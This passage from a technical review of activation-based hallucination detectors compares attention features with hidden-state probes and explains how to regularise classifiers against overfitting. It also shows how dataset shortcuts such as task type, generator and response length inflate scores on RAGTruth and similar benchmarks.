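Singh and colleagues attribute most of the signal to attention. In the random forest that forms part of their classifier, source attention and attention entropy account for over 88% of feature importance with every observer. O'Neill and colleagues found no stable pattern in attention but found one in the feed-forward blocks. The two studies measured different things, so both results can be correct.

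A column's importance in a random forest reflects how much the trees improve their predictions by splitting the data on it, and depends on which other columns are available. The two per-head attention signals make up 85% of the columns for Gemma 2 2B and 96% for Llama 3 8B. If every column were equally useful, attention would get 85% to 96% of the importance, so its share of just over 88% does not show that attention columns are more useful than the others. The forest also had access only to the lengths of the hidden states, not the full states, so the result compares attention with the other measurements in the table but cannot show where the observer holds the most information.

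O'Neill and colleagues started from a working probe and asked which parts of the model push its score up or down. For each head and feed-forward block, they multiplied its output by the gradient of the probe's score:

contribution = gradient of the score · output of the head or block

If the gradient is (1, −2) and a block adds (0.3, 0.1) to the residual stream, its contribution is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. These contributions were averaged over the final sentence in the 100 highest-scoring examples from each dataset. With a probe at layer 10 of Gemma 2 9B, the feed-forward blocks at layers 7 and 8 raised the score and the one at layer 9 lowered it. The pattern was the same for both sets of news summaries and for ContraTales. The contributions of attention heads fluctuated around zero, and the top heads differed between datasets.

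The activity that O'Neill and colleagues describe as late-layer is in layers 7 to 9 of a 42-layer model. These layers are late only relative to the probe at layer 10, which later layers can't affect. The averages could also hide the role of attention, because a head's contributions cancel out if it raises the score in one example and lowers it in another. Because the top 100 examples all had high scores, the analysis shows what raises the score, which may not be what separates unsupported sentences from supported ones.

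One possible explanation fits both sets of results. The observer needs attention to compare the response with the source, because only attention moves information between tokens. A feed-forward block can then process that information and write the result in the direction that the probe uses. Attention weights could therefore be useful features even if feed-forward blocks write most of the final signal.

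*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a similar division of labour for claims made from memory. When invented entities were compared with real ones, feed-forward blocks contributed over five times as much as attention to the difference along the detection direction. The model still answered 95% of questions about real entities correctly without attention's output in layers 17 to 25, but it answered none correctly when attention was removed from layer 13 onwards. Attention in the middle layers was therefore essential, even though feed-forward blocks contributed most of the signal. The test included no source to compare claims with, so it supports the explanation only by analogy.

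### Named features or raw hidden states

*FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison. It fits the same kind of logistic regression to different sets of features from four Qwen3 observers with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One set has seven simple attention statistics. A larger set records how much attention the most-attended positions receive in every head, compressed to 64 numbers. Another uses the hidden states from one middle layer, also compressed to 64 numbers. The table gives F1 averaged over the four observers.

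| Features | RAGTruth questions | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 attention statistics | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 64 numbers from hidden states | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 64 numbers from attention | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Both sets of 64 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

With the same number of inputs, attention and hidden states performed about equally well. Adding attention features to hidden states helped in some cases, and the gain was statistically significant for the 4B and 8B observers on HaluBench. However, 64 numbers may be too few for a fair test of hidden states, since Rathmayr and colleagues kept 512.

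Hidden states look stronger when results from separate studies are compared. With Qwen2.5 7B as the observer, Rathmayr's probe had an AUROC of 0.884 on RAGTruth, while Singh's best classifier had about 0.835, even with HHEM added. But Singh and colleagues cut each source to 1,200 characters, which could remove the passage needed to check a claim. They also trained on 10,563 responses instead of 15,090 and used a different test set, so the gap of 0.05 can't be attributed to the features alone. Dubanowska and colleagues describe SAPLMA, which uses only hidden states, as performing as well as ReDeEP on RAGTruth.

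O'Neill and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same examples. Their hidden-state probe beat lookback ratios by 5 to 8 points of F1 on news summaries and by 27 points on ContraTales, where lookback ratios scored 0.48. In ContraTales, the observer may need to attend to the same opening sentence whether the ending is contradictory or correct, in which case the amount of attention would do little to help distinguish the two.

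Named features can give a classifier fewer inputs to overfit. A lookback detector for Llama 2 7B has 1,024 inputs, compared with about 4,000 numbers in a hidden state. Named features don't always reduce the count this much, and Singh's detector for Llama 3 8B has 2,135 inputs. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) scores how much the model's components contribute to each update of the hidden state, and reports better detection with far fewer parameters than earlier methods.

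Attention features also help a reviewer see why the detector flagged a sentence. If several heads stopped attending to the source at a particular date, the reviewer knows to check that date. A high parametric knowledge score (PKS) is less helpful, because it could mean that the observer recalled a fact, corrected an error or processed something from the source. All of these features describe how the observer read the text, which may differ from how the generator made the mistake.

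Attention features also take more work to extract. Hidden states are available after any ordinary pass, but standard methods for collecting attention store a weight for every pair of tokens. For a layer with 32 heads, these weights take up about a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens. Volodichev and colleagues wrote software that computes the statistics without storing the weights. It adds 16% to the time for one pass of Qwen3 8B at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. Tan and colleagues needed an average of 42 seconds per example to compute ECS and PKS with a model less than a tenth the size of Qwen3 8B.

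## Fitting the classifier without overfitting

A classifier overfits when it fits details of its training examples that don't recur in new text. This can easily happen with activations, because the small model produces thousands of numbers for each response and a team may have labels for only a few hundred responses. Capacity control limits how closely a classifier can fit its training data, and the methods differ by type of classifier.

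### How the classifiers draw their boundaries

Suppose each sentence has only two features, an external context score (ECS) and a parametric knowledge score (PKS), so that every sentence is a point on a plane. Logistic regression draws a straight line through the plane and gives the sentences on one side a probability above 0.5 of being unsupported. With more features the line becomes a hyperplane, which is the same kind of flat boundary in more dimensions. Training looks for the weights *w* that minimise

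*C* × Σ lossᵢ + ½|*w*|²

The loss for one example is −ln of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. An L2 penalty is added to keep the weights small. *C* sets the balance between the loss and the penalty, and a lower *C* shrinks the weights more. The default in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, is 1.

The penalty also depends on the units of the features. If one feature ranges from 0 to 1,000 and another from 0 to 1, the first needs a weight a thousandth as large to have the same effect, so the penalty barely affects it. Rathmayr and colleagues therefore standardise every feature before fitting by subtracting its average over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation.

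A support vector machine (SVM) also draws a hyperplane, but it uses a different loss:

*C* × Σ max(0, 1 − *y*ᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ)) + ½|*w*|²

Here *f*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*, and *y* is +1 for an unsupported example and −1 for a supported one. Examples on the correct side and well clear of the boundary have zero loss, so the boundary depends only on the examples near it or on the wrong side, which are called support vectors. An SVM can also draw a curved boundary by scoring a new example on its similarity to each support vector, usually measured as exp(−γ × squared distance). A large γ limits each support vector's effect to its immediate surroundings, so the boundary can wrap around single training examples, while a small γ makes the boundary nearly flat. Both *C* and γ therefore limit how closely a curved SVM can fit the training data.

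Random forests and gradient boosting both combine many decision trees. A decision tree divides the examples with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether ECS is below 0.4. Each test uses one feature, so the tree splits the plane into rectangles and makes the same prediction everywhere inside a rectangle. A tree five tests deep has at most 2⁵ = 32 rectangles.

A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the examples, considers a random subset of features at each split, and averages the trees' predictions. Adding trees makes the average steadier but doesn't let the forest fit the data more closely. The main limits on how closely it fits are the depth of the trees and the minimum number of examples in each leaf.

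Gradient boosting builds its trees one after another, and each new tree predicts the errors that the previous ones left:

new score = old score + η × output of the new tree

If a sentence is unsupported (label 1) and its current predicted probability is 0.3, the remaining error is 0.7, so the next tree raises the score in that sentence's region of feature space. The learning rate η controls the size of each correction. Each added tree lets the classifier fit the training data more closely, so limiting the number of trees, their depth and η helps prevent overfitting. Wrong labels are a particular problem for boosting because a mislabelled sentence keeps a large error for longer than its neighbours do, so later trees increasingly fit the labelling mistakes.

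### A classifier can memorise and still do well

In *InterpDetect*, Tan and colleagues trained all four kinds of classifier on about 7,000 sentences and compared them on the remaining tenth of the data. XGBoost is a popular implementation of gradient boosting. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall and the 339 unsupported sentences in the validation set.

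| Classifier | Training F1 | Validation F1 | Unsupported sentences caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.784 | 0.729 | 241 | 81 |
| Support vector machine | 0.818 | 0.766 | 252 | 67 |
| Random forest | 0.780 | 0.736 | 245 | 82 |
| XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.751 | 250 | 77 |

Tan and colleagues limited the trees in both the random forest and XGBoost to a depth of 5, but only XGBoost fitted the training data almost perfectly. A single tree divides the 7,000 sentences among 32 rectangles, an average of about 220 each, so it cannot pick out individual sentences. The random forest averages such trees, which doesn't change that. XGBoost adds its trees together, and they left its other settings at the defaults of 100 trees and a learning rate of 0.3. A hundred overlapping sets of rectangles are enough to isolate nearly every sentence.

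Tan and colleagues concluded that XGBoost "exhibited severe overfitting" and chose the SVM, which was reasonable because it had the best validation score. But XGBoost came second, ahead of the two classifiers with small gaps between training and validation scores. Choosing by the size of the gap would have favoured the random forest, which caught fewer unsupported sentences than XGBoost and raised more false alarms. A wide gap shows that a classifier has memorised its training examples, but only the held-out score measures how well it does on new ones.

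The gap means that XGBoost's scores on its own training sentences are useless for setting a threshold. It also suggests that XGBoost could have improved with fewer trees or a lower learning rate. Tan and colleagues recommend stronger regularization or more data for such models, but they report results only for the default settings, so their comparison doesn't show how well a tuned XGBoost would have done.

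The validation scores may be biased towards XGBoost, because Tan and colleagues probably split the data by sentence rather than by source document. Such a split helps classifiers that memorise the most.

The SVM's lead is also small. It made 154 errors on about 780 sentences, and XGBoost made 166. If the two disagreed on 80 sentences, chance alone would produce a difference of 12 or more about one time in five. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) compared two other classifiers, logistic regression and a small neural network, on the activations of BERT, an older language model. The average difference between their scores was 0.022 with 64 test examples and 0.007 with 1,024. On one task, even 16,400 test examples were too few to establish that either classifier was better.

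### Why many dimensions make memorising easy

A flat boundary seems like a strict limit, but it stops being one when there are more dimensions than examples. Suppose there are *n* training examples with *d* features each, and the classifier should output +1 for the unsupported ones and −1 for the rest. Each example then gives one equation:

*w* · *x*ᵢ + *b* = *y*ᵢ

The *n* equations have *d* + 1 unknowns, namely the *d* weights and the constant *b*. If *d* is at least *n* − 1 and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on), the equations have a solution for any labels. A hyperplane can therefore separate the points even when their labels are assigned by coin flips.

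Thomas Cover published a formula in 1965 that counts how many of the 2ⁿ possible labellings a hyperplane can separate:

2 × [ C(*n*−1, 0) + C(*n*−1, 1) + … + C(*n*−1, *d*) ]

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Three points on a plane have eight labellings, and a straight line can separate all of them. For four points the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of 16. If the four points form a square, the two labellings that fail are those that give opposite corners the same label. When *n* reaches twice *d* + 1, a hyperplane can separate exactly half of the labellings, and beyond that the share falls quickly.

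In *PARALLAX*, an extreme case, Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained their DRIFT detector on 400 RAGTruth responses with 49,164 features each and kept another 100 responses for testing. By Cover's result, 399 dimensions would be enough to separate any labelling of 400 points. Many of DRIFT's features duplicate one another, but about 24,600 independent dimensions remain, so a perfect training score would be no evidence that the features carry any information about support.

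The L2 penalty may not help much at this scale. If all 49,164 features were standardised and independent, a classifier could give each of 400 random labels a probability of 99% using weights whose squares sum to only about 0.17. With *C* = 1, that would lower the penalised loss from 277 to about 4. Real hidden states are correlated, which makes random labels harder to fit, but the example shows why a default penalty can be far too weak. In their main text, Hussain and Kantarcioglu choose *C* by cross-validation from four values between 0.001 and 1, but their reproducibility notes give a fixed *C* of 1.

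A classifier that can memorise its training data can still work on new data. With the same number of features and training examples, DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.915 on HaluBench and 0.47 on RAGTruth. When many hyperplanes fit the training data, the penalty favours one with small weights, which leaves a wide margin between the two groups. If the real signal is strong, that hyperplane can still have roughly the right orientation. The number of dimensions alone therefore doesn't explain the failure on RAGTruth, where the labels may not have matched the responses.

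### Two ways to limit a linear probe

Rathmayr and colleagues ran the most informative test of capacity control. They had 15,090 labelled responses and at most 5,120 dimensions, so a hyperplane could not have separated most random labellings. Even so, logistic regression at the default *C* reached a training AUROC of up to 0.9995. That was with Qwen2.5 14B as the observer, and the test AUROC was only 0.801.

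They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to keep only the first few hundred components. The table gives test AUROC at the default *C*.

| Observer | Dimensions | All dimensions | 256 components | 512 components | 1,024 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,048 | 0.851 | 0.877 | 0.879 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 0.810 | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.786 | 0.881 | 0.888 | 0.882 |
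| Qwen2.5 14B | 5,120 | 0.801 | 0.892 | 0.894 | 0.892 |

With 512 components, test AUROC rose by 0.028–0.102, and the gap between training and test AUROC fell from 0.087–0.202 to 0.009–0.013. The exact number of components made little difference.

Standardising, projecting with PCA and applying the classifier's weights are all linear steps, so they combine into a single set of weights on the original hidden state. PCA therefore adds no complexity to the finished detector. It matters only during fitting, when it leaves 513 numbers to estimate instead of up to 5,121.

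A simple classifier can use all the dimensions of the hidden states with a tuned penalty. The default penalty caused the problem in these results, and either tuning it or reducing the hidden states to 512 components fixes it. Rathmayr and colleagues kept all the dimensions, tried 11 values of *C*, chose one using only the training data, and scored the result once on the test set. AUROC was 0.886 to 0.900, which is 0.006 to 0.010 higher than with 512 components. Adding a tuned penalty to the 512 components made little difference.

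The two methods overlap because an L2 penalty also acts most strongly on the directions with little variation. The arithmetic is simplest for ordinary linear regression, where the penalty multiplies the weight along each principal direction by

*v* / (*v* + λ)

where *v* is the variance in that direction and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a direction with a variance of 9 keeps 90% of its weight, one with a variance of 1 keeps 50%, and one with a variance of 0.1 keeps 9%. PCA makes the same kind of adjustment all at once, keeping 100% of the weight in the first 512 directions and none in the rest. Tuning the penalty may do slightly better because it can still make some use of a low-variance direction that helps.

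Rathmayr and colleagues kept the 512 components anyway. They had decided before seeing these results to switch only for a gain of more than 0.015, and PCA doesn't require a search for the best *C*. Using 512 components is reasonable with 15,090 examples, but not with a small dataset. PCA on 400 examples produces at most 399 components, which by Cover's result is still enough to separate any labelling. A team with a few hundred labels needs far fewer components or a much stronger penalty.

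A team can also overfit by trying many settings on the same test set. Rathmayr and colleagues chose the number of components on their test data, and they estimate that they scored about 944 configurations on it. To measure the effect of one such choice, they picked the best of 84 combinations of the probe with LettuceDetect on a random half of the test set, scored it on the other half, and repeated this 400 times. The winner's score on the half used to choose it was too high by 0.002 for AUROC and 0.007 for F1. The effect was small because the test set had 2,700 responses and the combinations were very similar. It would be larger with 100 test responses and more varied candidates.

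### Choosing a classifier with few labels

On their small training sets, Belikova and colleagues compared four classifiers, including logistic regression, CatBoost (another implementation of gradient boosting) and TabPFN. TabPFN is a transformer that its developers pretrained on a very large number of artificial tables. It takes the labelled examples and a new example together as input and predicts the new label in one pass. Its weights don't change when it is given a new dataset, so it cannot memorise the dataset the way XGBoost does. The version that Belikova and colleagues used accepts at most 500 features.

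The fourth was an attention-pooling probe, which learns how much weight to give each response token's hidden state and applies a linear classifier to the weighted average. Weighting tokens unequally could help it find a single wrong number in a long answer, but it has to learn the weights from the same few labels.

The table gives the AUROC of each classifier, averaged over three observers.

| Classifier | Electronics manuals | Expert questions | RAGTruth questions | Average | Average with one set of features |
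|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.716 | 0.820 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.761 |
| Logistic regression | 0.690 | 0.822 | 0.809 | 0.773 | 0.752 |
| CatBoost | 0.683 | 0.793 | 0.818 | 0.765 | 0.741 |
| Attention-pooling probe | 0.678 | 0.761 | 0.800 | 0.746 | 0.746 |

The first four columns of scores need some caution because, as Belikova and colleagues explain in a conference poster, they show the best performance across different training sizes and sets of features. TabPFN, logistic regression and CatBoost each had five sets of features, such as compressed hidden states or raw lookback ratios, while the attention-pooling probe had only one. The last column corrects for this by giving each classifier the single set of features that worked best for it across all three datasets. There, the scores for TabPFN, logistic regression and CatBoost each fall by more than 0.02, and the attention-pooling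 probe moves ahead of CatBoost.

TabPFN leads logistic regression by about 0.01 either way. That lead isn't consistent, since logistic regression did better when Gemma 2 9B was the observer (0.733 against 0.724). Each result is also an average of only three random samples of training data. TabPFN is worth trying on a small dataset, but logistic regression performs almost as well.

Belikova and colleagues report that performance levels off at about 250 training examples, and the poster recommends starting with that many. Their AUROC scores by training size are lower than those above, apparently because the scores are averages that include weaker combinations.

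| Labelled examples | Electronics manuals | Expert questions | RAGTruth questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.525 | 0.694 | 0.660 |
| 100 | 0.557 | 0.729 | 0.657 |
| 250 | 0.590 | 0.765 | 0.737 |
| 500 | 0.605 | 0.781 | 0.766 |
| 750 | 0.606 | 0.796 | – |
| 1,000 | 0.643 | 0.799 | – |

The scores keep rising beyond 250 training examples. On the manuals, each doubling of the training set added about 0.028 up to 250 examples and 0.026 from there to 1,000. On RAGTruth, each doubling added an average of 0.033 up to 250, and the next added 0.029. The gain per doubling slowed clearly only on the expert questions, from 0.031 to 0.017. Each further gain takes twice as many labels as the one before, so 250 may be a sensible place to pause and check whether more labelling is worthwhile. On the manuals, though, a detector with an AUROC of 0.59 isn't ready for use.

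The number of labels needed also varies between datasets. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that DRIFT and SAPLMA came close to their best scores on TruthfulQA with 250 examples. On HaluBench, their best single detector did about as well with 20 examples as with 400. A team can train on a quarter, a half and all of its labels and compare the scores. If the score still rises between half and all of the labels, more labels will probably help.

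### When a more flexible classifier wins

The strongest result in favour of boosted trees comes from school maths problems. In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) used the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B as it wrote each solution to predict whether it had solved the problem correctly. XGBoost consistently beat logistic regression and two small neural networks, even though each hidden state has 4,096 dimensions.

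This doesn't show that the boundary needs to be curved. Piotrowski and colleagues describe no tuning of the penalty for logistic regression. In Rathmayr's study, using the default penalty on hidden states from the same model lowered AUROC by about 0.1, which is enough to change the ranking of many classifiers. Piotrowski and colleagues' XGBoost model, by contrast, was sensibly constrained, with 30 trees and a learning rate of 0.1, and much more so than the version in *InterpDetect*. The task also differed because there was no source to check the answer against.

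Another option is to combine several classifiers. Singh and colleagues used stacking, in which a final classifier takes the predictions of the others as its inputs. They combined logistic regression, a random forest and two versions of gradient boosting, with another logistic regression as the final classifier. Stacking needs cross-validation because, if the final classifier learned from predictions on the training data, a component like Tan's XGBoost would look nearly perfect and get almost all the weight. With three-fold cross-validation, each component predicts only examples that it did not train on, so the final classifier can learn how reliable each component is.

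Singh and colleagues do not report how well each of the four components does alone, so their results don't show whether stacking helped. Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared a stack of four of their own detectors with the individual detectors. The stack's AUROC was 0.031 below that of the best single detector on TruthfulQA and 0.062 below it on RAGTruth. On HaluBench, they report a gain of 0.041 over DRIFT, but another detector in the stack scored 0.966 alone, higher than the stack's 0.956.

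Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, show how to compare classifiers fairly. They probed Gemma 2 9B on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task they tried logistic regression, PCA followed by logistic regression, nearest neighbours, XGBoost and a small neural network, with ten settings for each. They picked the method with the best validation AUROC and reported its score on separate test data. The test score therefore reflects the whole process of choosing a classifier, including the risk of choosing badly.

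Adding more candidates to such a comparison can make the result worse. When Kantamneni and colleagues added probes on sparse autoencoder features, the new probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly. Choosing by validation score also depends on validation data that resemble the test data. When they deliberately added errors to the training and validation labels, they compared logistic regression directly with a single alternative instead of using validation scores to pick a method. Validation scores call for the same caution when the labels come from an unreliable automatic detector.

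### A fitting procedure

These results support starting with a well-regularized linear classifier and using a more complicated one only if it performs better. The steps below assume the team has already chosen the observer and the features.

1. Set aside the test documents, along with every response to them, and leave them alone until the last step.

2. Divide the remaining documents into five folds for cross-validation, and keep all responses to a document in the same fold. Singh and colleagues describe a 70/15/15 split balanced by label and mention no grouping by source. If they assigned RAGTruth's responses at random, 99.8% of the test responses had at least one other response to the same source in the training data, because each source has six. Ungrouped folds also tend to favour too weak a penalty, because memorising a source then improves the validation score.

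3. Standardise the features, using averages and standard deviations from the training folds only. Do the same for PCA and for any feature selection that uses the labels. If the labels of the validation fold influence which features the classifier gets, its score will be too high.

4. Fit logistic regression with an L2 penalty. Try about ten values of *C*, spaced by factors of ten or less, and keep the one with the best average AUROC across the folds. If the smallest value wins, extend the search downwards, since the best penalty for thousands of features may be far stronger than the default. With only a few hundred labels, also try compressing the features to about 30 components, as Belikova and colleagues did.

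5. Compare the training and validation scores. If the gap is wide, try a stronger penalty or fewer components, but keep the change only if the validation score improves.

6. Try one or two more flexible classifiers on the same folds, such as an SVM with a curved boundary, TabPFN or gradient boosting. Tune their limits as carefully as the penalty in step 4, and for boosting, stop adding trees when the validation score stops rising.

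7. Decide in advance how large a gain would justify the extra complexity. Rathmayr and colleagues used 0.015 AUROC, and a small dataset calls for a larger margin because its scores are noisier. If no flexible classifier clears the margin, keep logistic regression.

8. Refit the chosen classifier on all the training documents and score it once on the test documents. That score applies to new documents of the same kind, and a detector can still fail on a different dataset.

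## Testing for shortcuts in the data

Testing a classifier on held-out documents shows whether it has memorised its training examples, but not whether it has learned to recognise unsupported claims. The test documents come from the same benchmark as the training documents, so a classifier can do well on both by relying on what researchers call a shortcut, a property that predicts the label in one dataset but has no bearing on whether the source supports the claim. Suppose most of a benchmark's unsupported responses describe restaurants and most of its supported ones summarise news. A classifier that only recognises restaurants will do well in both training and testing, but it will be useless to a company whose documents are all about restaurants, because it will label every response unsupported.

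### Task type

RAGTruth comes close to this example. Dubanowska and colleagues noticed that several studies reported a single score across its three tasks, although data-to-text responses contain far more errors than those for the other two. They tested a rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else. On Llama 2 7B's test responses, the rule had an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.733 for ReDeEP's token version and 0.704 for SAPLMA.

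The rule's score follows from the number of unsupported responses in each task.

| Task | Unsupported | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 123 | 27 |
| Question answering | 52 | 98 |
| Summarisation | 51 | 99 |
| Total | 226 | 224 |

These responses make 226 × 224 = 50,624 pairs for AUROC to compare. The rule ranks a pair correctly when the unsupported response is data-to-text and the supported one isn't, which happens in 123 × 197 = 24,231 pairs. It ranks 103 × 27 = 2,781 pairs the wrong way round. The other 23,612 are ties, and each tie counts as half:

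(24,231 + 11,806) / 50,624 = 0.712

Only 27% of the pairs compare two responses from the same task, so a pooled AUROC mostly measures how well a detector ranks responses from different tasks. Within single tasks, ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.636 for question answering, 0.577 for summarisation and 0.395 for data-to-text. If these figures and the pooled AUROC come from the same scores, ReDeEP ranked about 55% of the same-task pairs and 80% of the cross-task pairs correctly. The rule, which doesn't use the text, ranks 79% of the cross-task pairs correctly.

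The rule does about as well for other generators. For Llama 2 13B, it scores 0.809, while the best version of ReDeEP scores 0.824. For GPT-4, which makes far fewer errors, the rule still scores 0.776.

A classifier can easily find this shortcut in activations. The data-to-text prompts contain a restaurant's record in JSON, a format for structured data. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression to recognise these prompts from the last token's final-layer activations in Llama 2 7B, and it separated them perfectly from the others on the test set (AUROC 1.0). This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that any particular detector uses it. The drop in ReDeEP's scores within tasks is better evidence that a detector does.

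F1 can hide the problem even within one task. In the data-to-text task, 82% of responses are unsupported, so flagging all of them gives an F1 of 0.90. SAPLMA did this, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.82. ReDeEP's F1 on the same responses was 0.770, which is higher than its 0.457 on question answering but lower than the score from flagging everything.

Dubanowska and colleagues trace the problem to later studies that pooled RAGTruth results across tasks, not to the dataset itself. They point out that Niu and colleagues had reported their results separately for each task.

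Rathmayr and colleagues report that their best probe has an AUROC of 0.894 on the pooled test set, compared with 0.880 on data-to-text, 0.858 on question answering and 0.838 on summarisation. The average for the three tasks is 0.859, so pooling adds about 0.035. Flagging every data-to-text response and no others would score about 0.72 on the same 2,700 responses. Most of the probe's performance therefore comes from something other than telling the tasks apart.

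Pooling flattered MiniCheck more. Its pooled AUROC was 0.663, but within single tasks it scored only 0.490 to 0.605.

Rathmayr's within-task scores are also well above the 0.64 to 0.69 that Dubanowska and colleagues got from logistic regression on hidden states. They used only the last token's hidden states and trained on one generator's responses, about a sixth of the data. Both differences would lower their scores, so the two results don't conflict.

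### The generator and the length of the response

An observer model's activations may also indicate which generator wrote a response. In RAGTruth's test set, the share of unsupported responses ranges from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral 7B. Ranking responses only by their generator's rate would give an AUROC of about 0.72, as high as the task rule's. When Rathmayr and colleagues scored their probe on each generator's responses separately, it averaged 0.857.

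The averages over tasks (0.859) and over generators (0.857) each control for only one shortcut. Comparing responses only when they share both a task and a generator would control for both. This would give 18 groups of 150 responses, and some would contain very few unsupported responses, since GPT-4 has only 42 across all three tasks. The average over the groups would still be informative, and anyone can compute it because Rathmayr and colleagues have released their probe's prediction for every response.

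Response length is a third possible shortcut. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) sorted Llama 2 13B's RAGTruth responses by length and found unsupported claims in 27% of the shortest fifth and 85% of the longest. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that on question-answering datasets, simple length statistics often detected errors as well as more sophisticated methods did.

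Length is partly a legitimate signal, because a longer response makes more claims and has more chances to get one wrong. But users need to distinguish careful long answers from careless ones, and a detector that measures only length can't help them do that.

In Rathmayr's test set, response length alone gives an AUROC of 0.664. Within tasks, length is useful only for question answering (0.712) and is close to chance for summarisation (0.515) and data-to-text (0.482). Part of the pooled AUROC again reflects task type, because summaries are the shortest responses and data-to-text has most of the errors.

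To control for length, Rathmayr and colleagues divided the responses into ten groups by length and compared responses only within each group. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of its performance. They did not report this control for question answering alone, where length matters most, but the probe's AUROC on that task is 0.858, still well above the 0.712 for length alone.

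Reporting results separately by output length can reveal weaknesses that don't show in the average. The detector in *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.955 to 0.980 in all four length quartiles. On the longest tenth of outputs its AUROC was 0.865, although that group contained only 31 outputs and the margin of error was 0.08.

A benchmark's labelling rules can also act as a shortcut. A probe can learn RAGTruth's rule for empty fields from the training labels and get credit for applying it on the test set. Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge that results on RAGTruth alone can't show whether a probe tracks support or the dataset's annotation rules. They add that the dataset is older than all four of their observers, which may have seen its responses during pretraining.

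### Answer text in ready-made pairs

Datasets that supply a correct and an incorrect answer to each question have a different weakness, because the two answers often differ in wording. Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured this with a control called TxtEmb, which doesn't use a language model. It represents each answer by its words, giving rare words more weight, and computes the cosine similarity between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer. The control's AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

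Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that the prompts for these four datasets contain both answers, so a detector could find the label by comparing them. When they tested their DRIFT detector on HaluEval questions with responses the model wrote freely, its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

The shortcut may not explain all of this large drop. Freely written answers contain different errors, which may be harder to spot, and they need new labels. Still, the result fits what Lee and colleagues found on TruthfulQA, where a direction learned from ready-made pairs was no better than chance on answers the model wrote itself.

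The 0.98 also needs careful reading because TxtEmb uses the reference answer, which is effectively the answer key. As printed, its formula gives a single number for each pair of answers, but AUROC needs a separate score for each answer. If the program compares every answer with the reference, the correct answer matches itself perfectly, which almost guarantees an AUROC near 1. A detector that reads one answer at a time can't make this comparison, so a fairer control for it is a classifier that gets the same text as the observer and uses only the words.

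Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat a detector's score as suspect if it is within 0.05 of TxtEmb's. This is a useful warning sign, but two methods can have the same AUROC and make different mistakes. They also apply the rule unevenly. Their table marks a variant of DRIFT that scored 0.95, but lists DRIFT itself as the best result free of the artefact, even though its 0.96 is only 0.02 below TxtEmb's score. A later table gives DRIFT 0.91 on HaluEval, and DRIFT's MedHallu score is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another.

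Detectors don't always use a shortcut that exists in the data. SAPLMA scored just 0.54 on HaluEval in the same experiments, even though the wording revealed the correct label.

### Why two studies disagree about RAGTruth

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that RAGTruth is unsolved for detectors that use activations. According to their summary, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, none significantly better than chance. Rathmayr's four probes, however, all scored close to 0.9.

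| | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Rathmayr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training responses | 400 | 15,090 |
| Test responses | 100 | 2,700 |
| Inputs to the classifier | 49,164 (DRIFT), 8,192 (SAPLMA) | 512 |
| Pooling | Mean (DRIFT), last token (SAPLMA) | Mean |
| Numerical precision | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Model that reads the text | Llama 3.3 70B | Four models, 3B to 14B |
| AUROC | 0.47 (DRIFT), 0.46 (SAPLMA) | 0.879 to 0.894 |

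Training size accounts for some of the gap. In cross-validation on 5,000 responses, Rathmayr's probes scored 0.09 to 0.15 lower than in their final results. The scores would probably fall further with 400 responses, but probably not to chance, since Belikova's classifiers did well on RAGTruth's questions with 500 labelled examples.

The number of input features can't be the whole explanation, because DRIFT did well on HaluBench with as many features and just as few training examples. Pooling can't explain DRIFT's result, since DRIFT averages over the response just as Rathmayr's probe does. Pooling could explain part of SAPLMA's result, but Rathmayr's probes on the second-last token still scored well above chance.

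Low precision is also unlikely to be the cause. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 4-bit weights throughout, whereas Rathmayr's losses came from changing the precision between training and use. The prompts are harder to compare, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu say only that the model read the prompt followed by the response.

The small test set can't explain such a large gap either. With about 31 unsupported and 69 supported responses, a detector with no skill will usually have an AUROC between 0.38 and 0.62. This range is too wide to rank the 22 methods, but a detector with a true AUROC of 0.75 would almost never score 0.47.

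The most likely explanation is still that Llama 3.3 wrote its own answers, which would mean RAGTruth's labels don't apply to the text the detectors scored. HaluBench is consistent with this, because its labels came from an automated judge that could have labelled new answers.

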